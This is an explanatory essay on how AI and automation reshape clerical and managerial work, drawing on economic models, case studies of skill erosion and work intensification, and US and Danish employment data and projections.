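In Ide and Talamàs's model of knowledge work, every case has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a person with knowledge z can solve the share z of all cases. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who take cases as they come. More knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help with the cases that workers can't finish. If each request for help takes a solver h times as long as a worker spends on a case, one solver can support

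number of workers = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

For example, if workers can solve 80% of cases themselves and each request for help takes the solver a quarter as long as a case takes a worker, one solver can support 20 workers. If workers can solve only 60%, one solver can support 10.

The effect of adding AI depends on how much it knows and whether it can handle cases alone:

| Kind of AI | Who receives the exceptions | Who gains |
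|---|---|---|
| Works alone and knows about as much as a worker | The most knowledgeable people receive the AI's. Less knowledgeable solvers, including some former workers, receive those of the remaining human workers. | The most knowledgeable. The least knowledgeable lose. |
| Works alone and knows about as much as a solver | The AI receives those of the least knowledgeable people. The most knowledgeable people receive the AI's, and some former solvers go back to routine work. | Both the most and the least knowledgeable |
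| Only gives advice | People handle every case and ask either the AI or a more knowledgeable person for help. | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

When AI works alone, only people who know more than it does can help with the problems it can't solve. The least knowledgeable workers lose out because they compete with the AI and the best problem solvers no longer have time to help them. A company or regulator that limits AI to giving advice would help these workers but reduce total output.

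The model fits two studies whose results otherwise seem to conflict. The sales chatbot did its stage of the work alone, and skilled agents benefited most. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, the AI only suggested replies, and newer and less skilled workers benefited most. The two companies differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't test the model. The comparison does suggest that an office whose AI settles invoices alone will need its best clerks for the remaining invoices, while an office that gives every clerk an AI assistant can trust newer clerks with harder ones. A manager may get fewer questions from staff who can ask the AI, but an AI that works alone may refer more questions to the manager.

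The model's weakest assumption is that all tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, so that anything the AI can't do is harder for people than everything it can do. Faint print is a counterexample, because a beginner can handle cases where the AI fails to read it. The model also assumes that each person's knowledge is fixed, so it doesn't show how people will become the next generation of solvers.

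### Whether people are left with the interesting work

Interviews with staff after their employers introduced RPA give some support to the claim that automation leaves people the interesting work. Staaby, Hansen and Grønli (2021) studied three organisations in Oslo in *Automation of Routine Work*. They report in Kristiania's *What if your work was automated?* (2021) that most employees found their work more enriching afterwards, but some ended up with more routine work. People who could shape their own jobs often used the time saved to learn new skills or work more closely with others. Staff in all three organisations had also helped to map the process and run the robot, so the results may be less favourable where head office installs a robot without involving them.

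In *Leveraging Automation*, a student thesis on a global food manufacturer, Junod found that employees spent less time on routine tasks and more on analysis and strategy after the company introduced RPA and software that reads documents. Their relationships with colleagues changed little.

Reactions were more mixed at a financial institution in New Zealand. Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn (2023), in *What if your colleague is a bot?*, found that employees who had seen the robots as a threat beforehand disliked their added responsibilities and the robots' performance. Those who saw the robots as teammates gave them human names, joked that a broken one was taking a sick day, and appreciated having less to do. The researchers also warn that a job with only complex tasks has less variety than one that mixes simple and complex tasks, and that staff may have to take on the work of colleagues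 who have left.

The link between expectations and experience is hard to interpret. Fear may have led people to judge the robots more harshly, or the people who feared them may have had the most to lose. Interviews with current employees also miss anyone who lost a job or left because of the change. The interviews show that RPA can make work more interesting, particularly when staff have a say in it, but not how often it does.

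RPA mostly takes over clerical steps, but AI can also do the writing and analysis that many people enjoy. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on questions such as whether the task made them happy or gave them freedom. They then had GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. They compared 3,179 tasks that were highly exposed to AI, by a patent-based score, with 2,349 that were less exposed. The highly exposed tasks scored higher for happiness, freedom and creativity, while the less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, relationships and contact in person.

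Simulated ratings are an unusual way to measure what makes people happy. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale, slightly more than the workers' ratings differed from one another. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences between the groups remained, but the difference in creativity did not. The study also measured which tasks are exposed to AI, not how people use it. Preparing data and writing reports are both exposed, but an analyst who enjoys writing would have a very different job if AI prepared the data than if AI wrote the report and the analyst checked it.

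The result is still a good reason to doubt that AI will take the dull tasks first. It also fits a prediction by Sharon Blanchard, who teaches business administration at an Iowa college. She told Gravelle that clerks' jobs would come to centre on customer service and communication. Clerks may not enjoy that change, just as the less skilled sales agents did not enjoy theirs.

There is less evidence about managers. Koponen, Julkunen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 middle managers at a financial services company. The managers saw some AI systems as technical tools and others as coworkers, and the two kinds affected their work differently. Asking whether "AI" makes a manager's job better or worse is therefore probably too broad.

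### Work that becomes denser and broader

People may also fill the time AI saves with more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. Ye told Counts in an interview for the university that she regularly watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. According to Information Age, the study covered engineering, product, design, research and operations staff, who used AI voluntarily.

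Ye and Ranganathan found that work intensified. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. Product managers wrote code, for example, and engineers spent time helping colleagues who were learning to program with AI. People also sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once while AI ran in the background. Many found this exciting in the moment, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

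Ye worries that the extra effort will become the new standard. If an analyst who used to write two reports a week writes four a week for a month out of enthusiasm, a manager may start to plan for four.

The study is good evidence of how work can intensify, because Ye saw it happen over months. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens or how much of it AI causes, because the research was still in progress, covered one technology company, and had no comparison group without AI. A small company can also get busier because it is growing. The employees chose to use AI and could take on new projects, which a clerk with a fixed queue of invoices usually can't do.

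In the Copilot experiment, by contrast, workers offered the assistant spent about 0.3 fewer hours a week on email outside regular hours. The experiment's random comparison group makes this stronger evidence about cause. But the figure covers only email, and workers could have started more of other kinds of work in the evening. The tools also differed, because an agent that can run in the background gives people a reason to start a task before they go home, whereas an assistant that summarises an email helps them finish one.

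Both results could hold at the same company. Ye recommends scheduling pauses before major decisions, collecting non-urgent updates and protecting time for uninterrupted work. The study didn't test whether these measures help.

### How an accounting firm lost a skill

Skill erosion is losing, or never developing, the ability to do or judge a task because software does it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case the researchers found by accident while studying automation at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm.

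The skill was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Suppose a company buys a machine for €10,000 and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, at €2,000 a year. If the tax rules let it deduct €2,500 in the first year, the accountant has to record the €500 difference and track it in later years. With hundreds of assets and rules that change often, small mistakes can build up for years and become very hard to trace.

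In 2008 the firm bought a program that did all this and produced a finished tax report. It was very reliable, and over the next seven years the accountants stopped following what it did. They rarely opened its explanations, paid little attention to training and sent its reports without examining them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant copied the answer the program suggested. Managers saw no errors, so they had no obvious reason to insist on training. They relied on one expert user to keep everyone else informed.

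In 2015 the firm decided to replace the program with a general accounting system that lacked those functions, and the expert left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax rules, and some of the accountants hadn't known this was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier. When the head of the department, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant could say only that they came from the program's report.

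Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Reliable software makes people comfortable, so they pay less attention and lose skill. The task then becomes harder to do without the software, which makes them rely on it more. People don't notice the lost skill until the software is gone or makes a mistake.

The researchers couldn't measure the accountants' skills before and after, so they relied mainly on what people remembered. Two had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never fully learned the work, which was part of the problem. But an accountant with long experience also struggled, so inexperience alone doesn't explain it.

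The case also doesn't show that buying the program was a mistake. The firm got seven years of correct reports and a lot of free time, and the paper doesn't weigh these benefits against the errors and retraining. Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again, but these accountants were still legally responsible for reports they could no longer judge. That would have been a problem even if the firm had kept the program.

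The accountants recovered the skill by studying tax law, working through old cases and reconstructing the program's calculations in Excel. Managers made training compulsory and had them write manuals. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm had begun to automate the repetitive parts again. Team leaders now expected staff to solve problems among themselves before asking for help.

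### How juniors learn when the simple cases go

A new clerk traditionally starts with ordinary invoices and moves on to difficult ones. If software handles the ordinary ones, the clerk has to start with exceptions, and may not know enough to recognise what makes them exceptional. Ide and Talamàs cite mixed evidence from professional services on what happens to juniors when AI takes over their simple work. One study found that junior analysts in investment banks had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to help with. In a 2022 survey, merger lawyers said AI document review let juniors spend more time with clients and on legal analysis.

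Recent studies have measured only the early stages of learning. Ma and colleagues found that beginners can use AI to produce analyses they don't understand, and Kewenig and colleagues found that planning before AI writes a draft can improve people's later work. Neither study followed trainees long enough to show whether they became good analysts.

An office could keep some simple cases for practice. In the invoice example, trainees could process one in 20 of the 400 ordinary invoices by hand before seeing the software's version. At three minutes each, this would take up one of the 20 hours the software saves each day, or somewhat more while the trainees are slow. Comparing the two versions would also give the office a random check on the software. A trainee analyst could rebuild an occasional monthly report from the original files, and a new manager could decide some cases before seeing the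 AI's recommendation. The accounting firm's experience suggests that the practice has to be compulsory, because people see little reason to do it while the software works.

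## From changed tasks to numbers of jobs

A company whose software handles the simple cases may hire fewer juniors, or it may keep all its staff and process more cases. The outcome depends on how much labour the software saves, how much demand rises when each case costs less, and whether someone else can take over the remaining tasks.

### Why a saved hour is not a lost job

The labour an office needs is

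hours of work = number of cases × hours per case

If software cuts the hours per case by a share s, total hours stay level only if the number of cases grows by

growth needed = 1 ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Suppose ten clerks process 1,000 claims a week. If each claim takes 30% less labour, seven clerks can process the same 1,000. To keep all ten busy, the office needs about 1,430 claims a week (1,000 ÷ 0.7), an increase of 43%.

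| Labour saved per case | Growth in cases that keeps employment level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Demand rarely grows that much, because labour is only part of the price. If an outside firm processes the claims and wages are half its costs, a 30% labour saving lets it cut its price by 15% at most, and that cut would have to bring in 43% more claims. Demand for clerical work inside a company grows even less. If accounts clerks make up 2% of a furniture company's costs, saving 30% of their work lowers total costs by 0.6%, which is very unlikely to raise furniture sales by 43%. The company may still give its clerks new work, such as querying small overcharges. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that lower prices can also create jobs in other industries, because customers can spend what they save there.

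The number of jobs also depends on whether fewer people can cover the remaining tasks. If ten accounts clerks in one office each save 30% of their time, seven of them can do the remaining work. If ten receptionists at ten separate front desks save just as much, the employer can't cut any posts, because every desk still needs somebody.

Tasks can also move to another occupation. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects typists to lose work to software and to other employees who do their own typing.

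### The long decline in clerical jobs

The number of Americans working as secretaries or administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, according to *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*, an Associated Press article (Savage, 2026). This is a fall of 40%, or about 2.5% a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI can't explain any decline in the first 18 of those years. Savage mentions word processing, speech-to-text software and scheduling tools as earlier causes. Some of the work may also have moved abroad; one American chief executive in the article has an executive assistant in El Salvador.

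Clerical employment as a whole shows a similar long decline. The table gives the number of full-time employees in a BLS household survey, as published by FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

| Year | All office and administrative support | General office clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 16.0 million | Not compared |
| 2022 | 12.8 million | 959,000 |
| 2023 | 12.5 million | 926,000 |
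| 2024 | 12.2 million | 905,000 |
| 2025 | 12.8 million | 1,046,000 |

The figure for 2000 is the average of the four quarters in FRED's *Employed full time* (2025). By 2022, a fifth of these jobs had gone. FRED (2026) shows a further fall of 5% by 2024, followed by a complete recovery in 2025. Somebody writing in 2024 could easily have attributed the 5% fall to AI.

The recovery is also doubtful. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) shows the number of general office clerks rising by 16% in one year, with no obvious reason for so much hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with earlier years, partly because a government shutdown stopped it collecting data that October. One missing month seems too little to explain the jump, so much of it may be survey error. Neither the fall after 2022 nor the rebound is reliable evidence of AI's effect.

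Another BLS dataset shows that the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% from May 2024 to May 2025, and the number of secretaries outside medical, legal and executive work fell by 1.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The decline for secretaries is no faster than the 2.5% a year over the previous two decades, though the two figures cover slightly different groups. The decline in customer service jobs looks more like a recent change.

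The same article follows 18 occupations that BLS identified in 2024 as likely to be affected by AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% while total employment grew by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, it fell by 1.6%, the second consecutive fall of that size. The decline is consistent with what BLS expected, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause, since many clerical occupations were already shrinking.

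### Official projections to 2035

BLS expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, more than any other major occupational group. That is a fall of 4.0%, while total employment grows by 3.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives the details:

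| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −5.3% |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | −6.0% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1,889,800 | −6.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −5.6% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | −1.7% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | −15.9% |
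| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% |
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −34.4% |

The steepest declines are in small occupations that consist mostly of entering or processing information. Employment of receptionists, who also have to be at the desk, falls very little. The table shows more than twice as many general office clerks as the household survey, which counts only full-time employees and relies on people's descriptions of their own jobs. Figures from the two sources therefore shouldn't be combined.

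AI is only one of the causes behind these projections. TechInformed reports that BLS expects automated phone systems to replace switchboard operators, and a mix of AI, text recognition and mobile data capture to replace data entry keyers. High exposure to AI also doesn't necessarily mean that an occupation will lose jobs. BLS puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its highest exposure category, but it expects employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%.

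The projections are probably cautious. BLS says it is generally conservative in adjusting for new technology, for instance doing so when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. It expects customer service to lose 141,800 jobs in ten years, but the Daily Herald's figures show a loss of 130,180 in the year to May 2025. The number of secretary jobs would fall by about 22% in a decade if it kept declining at 2.5% a year.

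Shrinking occupations still hire people to replace workers who leave. Office and administrative support is projected to lose an average of about 75,000 jobs a year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 1.7 million openings a year as workers leave these occupations permanently. Employers could therefore make most of the reduction by leaving vacancies unfilled, which would be easier on current clerks than on people looking for their first office job.

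### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Employment totals combine the effect of AI with everything else that affects hiring, so *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with similar ones that hadn't. The study surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants and customer support specialists. The latest round, in late 2024, received responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The study linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation, and tracked how the differences between the groups changed after ChatGPT appeared.

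They found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. The margin of error excludes average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Hiring, dismissals and total staff changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and at other workplaces.

Most chatbot users (85%) said they had spent saved time on other tasks in their job. About 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Even in workplaces that encouraged use and provided a company chatbot and training, only 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. When sixteen people each save half an hour a day, an employer can't easily cut one post, especially if they do different jobs.

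The study has two important limits. First, its records end in December 2024, before most offices had access to capable agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, reports that the company's agent Codex had more than five times as many weekly users in June 2026 as in January. Second, the Danish surveys asked about chatbots that employees use, so a company that replaced half its phone staff with a voice bot but gave the rest no chatbot could count as a workplace that hadn't adopted AI.

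### Young workers on American payrolls

American payroll data give more cause for concern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. The August 2026 revision finds no widespread job loss due to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

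This doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers explain that young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the less exposed ones it rose by about 10%. The gap is

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

so about half of it comes from growth in other jobs. The trend is also easy to misread. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13% and then 16%, but with a different method. By the current measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in the following eleven months.

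The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay has changed little. It is largest in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. In occupations where AI mostly assists people, employment is level or rising.

*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, argues that the decline started too early for AI to be the main cause. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, when companies had barely begun to build it into their systems. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising interest rates. Many of these jobs are in industries such as finance and information, which the two economists consider especially sensitive to interest rates.

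They also show that a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300. Every older group stays the same size. A gap between young and old is therefore weak evidence that employers are replacing juniors in particular.

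The ageing effect can explain why exposed occupations fell behind others only if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones, which either AI or interest rates could have caused. It also doesn't explain why the gap keeps growing. After a single one-year hiring freeze, the young group would stay a quarter smaller for about three more years and then recover. Exposed occupations must have kept hiring too few young people for the gap to widen through 2026.

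Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that jobs exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. They partly agreed with their critics about timing. When they allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs became noticeable only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

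The August revision contains evidence for both sides. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The estimates that allow for changes within firms have also become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not proof of what AI caused.

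Government records don't settle the question. Tucker (2026) found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release, but according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), some of these trends may have started earlier.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young Danes in exposed occupations, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not cause it. AI is therefore unlikely to explain most of the early decline, at least in Denmark. But their data end in 2024, the year the American decline first becomes noticeable after allowing for changes within firms. AI may well have contributed to the decline since then, and Danish records for 2025 and 2026 would be a good test of this.

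### What executives expect

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years.

That answer is consistent with the payroll results. If a firm hires two experienced analysts instead of two graduates, its executive can truthfully report no change in employment.

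For the next three years, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7%. The British expected a cut of 1.4% and the Americans 1.2%. The executives chose between five broad answers, so the averages depend on the numbers the researchers assigned to each. They counted any change of more than 5% as 7.5%, and any smaller change as 2.5%. Since 8% of firms expected a large cut and 18% a small one, the expected cuts come to

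0.08 × 7.5% + 0.18 × 2.5% = 1.05%

and firms that expected to grow bring the average back to about 0.7%. More than half of the expected cuts therefore come from just 8% of firms. If those firms in fact cut 15% of their jobs, the overall average would be about 1.3%.

The British and American executives have been good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. AI's effect over three years is harder to predict, and the British estimate rose from 0.8% to 1.4% in less than a year. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The survey also leaves out future firms, which may create some of the new jobs.

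The researchers asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them. About two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which fits the pattern in the American payroll data.

### What happens to the people who leave

A firm's total employment can stay level while some of its workers end up worse off. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) followed workers at Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016. It identified years in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on outside automation services. These included automated customer service as well as self-service checkouts and warehouse systems.

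After such a year, employees who had been at the firm for at least three years became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost an average of 10% of one year's wages, mostly because they spent more time out of work. Benefits covered only part of the loss. Older and lower-paid workers lost the most, and more of the older workers retired early.

The researchers found no such losses when firms invested in computers. This supports the distinction between automating work and giving people a better tool, although the study predates generative AI and its data don't show which workers were clerks. The losses among older workers are a particular concern for secretaries. Savage reports that 34% of US secretaries and administrative assistants are 55 or older, compared with 23% of all US workers.

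### Whether companies will need fewer managers

An office with 100 clerks and one manager for every ten has ten managers. If software reduces the number of clerks to 70, the office needs only seven. But if the remaining clerks handle only difficult cases and ask for help more often, each manager may be able to supervise only seven of them, and the office will still need ten managers.

The official projections don't suggest a collapse in demand for office managers. The list of the 30 occupations that BLS expects to lose the most jobs includes supervisors of retail sales staff but no office managers or supervisors of clerks. The smallest loss on the list is 13,200 jobs, so BLS must expect clerical supervisors to lose no more than that. The flatter hierarchies at startups built around AI suggest lower demand for managers, but those companies are young and have never had layers of management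 to remove.

### How to read announcements of job cuts

When a company announces that AI will replace part of its back office, it reveals its intentions, and perhaps what it wants investors to believe. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says that automation may explain some narrow layoffs, but that others seem intended to free up money for AI investment or to undo excessive hiring during the pandemic.

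Job cuts that pay for AI are hard to classify. Suppose a company dismisses 100 clerks who cost €50,000 each and spends the €5 million on data centres. The clerks lost their jobs because of AI, but no software does their work, so either their colleagues do it or it doesn't get done.

How well a company copes after replacing staff with software is better evidence than its announcement. If the software can do the clerks' work, the company should be able to handle as many cases as before without longer delays, more overtime or new contractors. Commonwealth Bank's plan to replace staff with a voice bot failed this test within weeks.

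Announcements of job cuts also miss the jobs that companies leave unfilled. According to SIEPR, human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. A company that decides not to replace a retiring clerk has no reason to announce it. A count of announced cuts can therefore miss much of AI's effect on employment, even when it overstates how many people AI has displaced.
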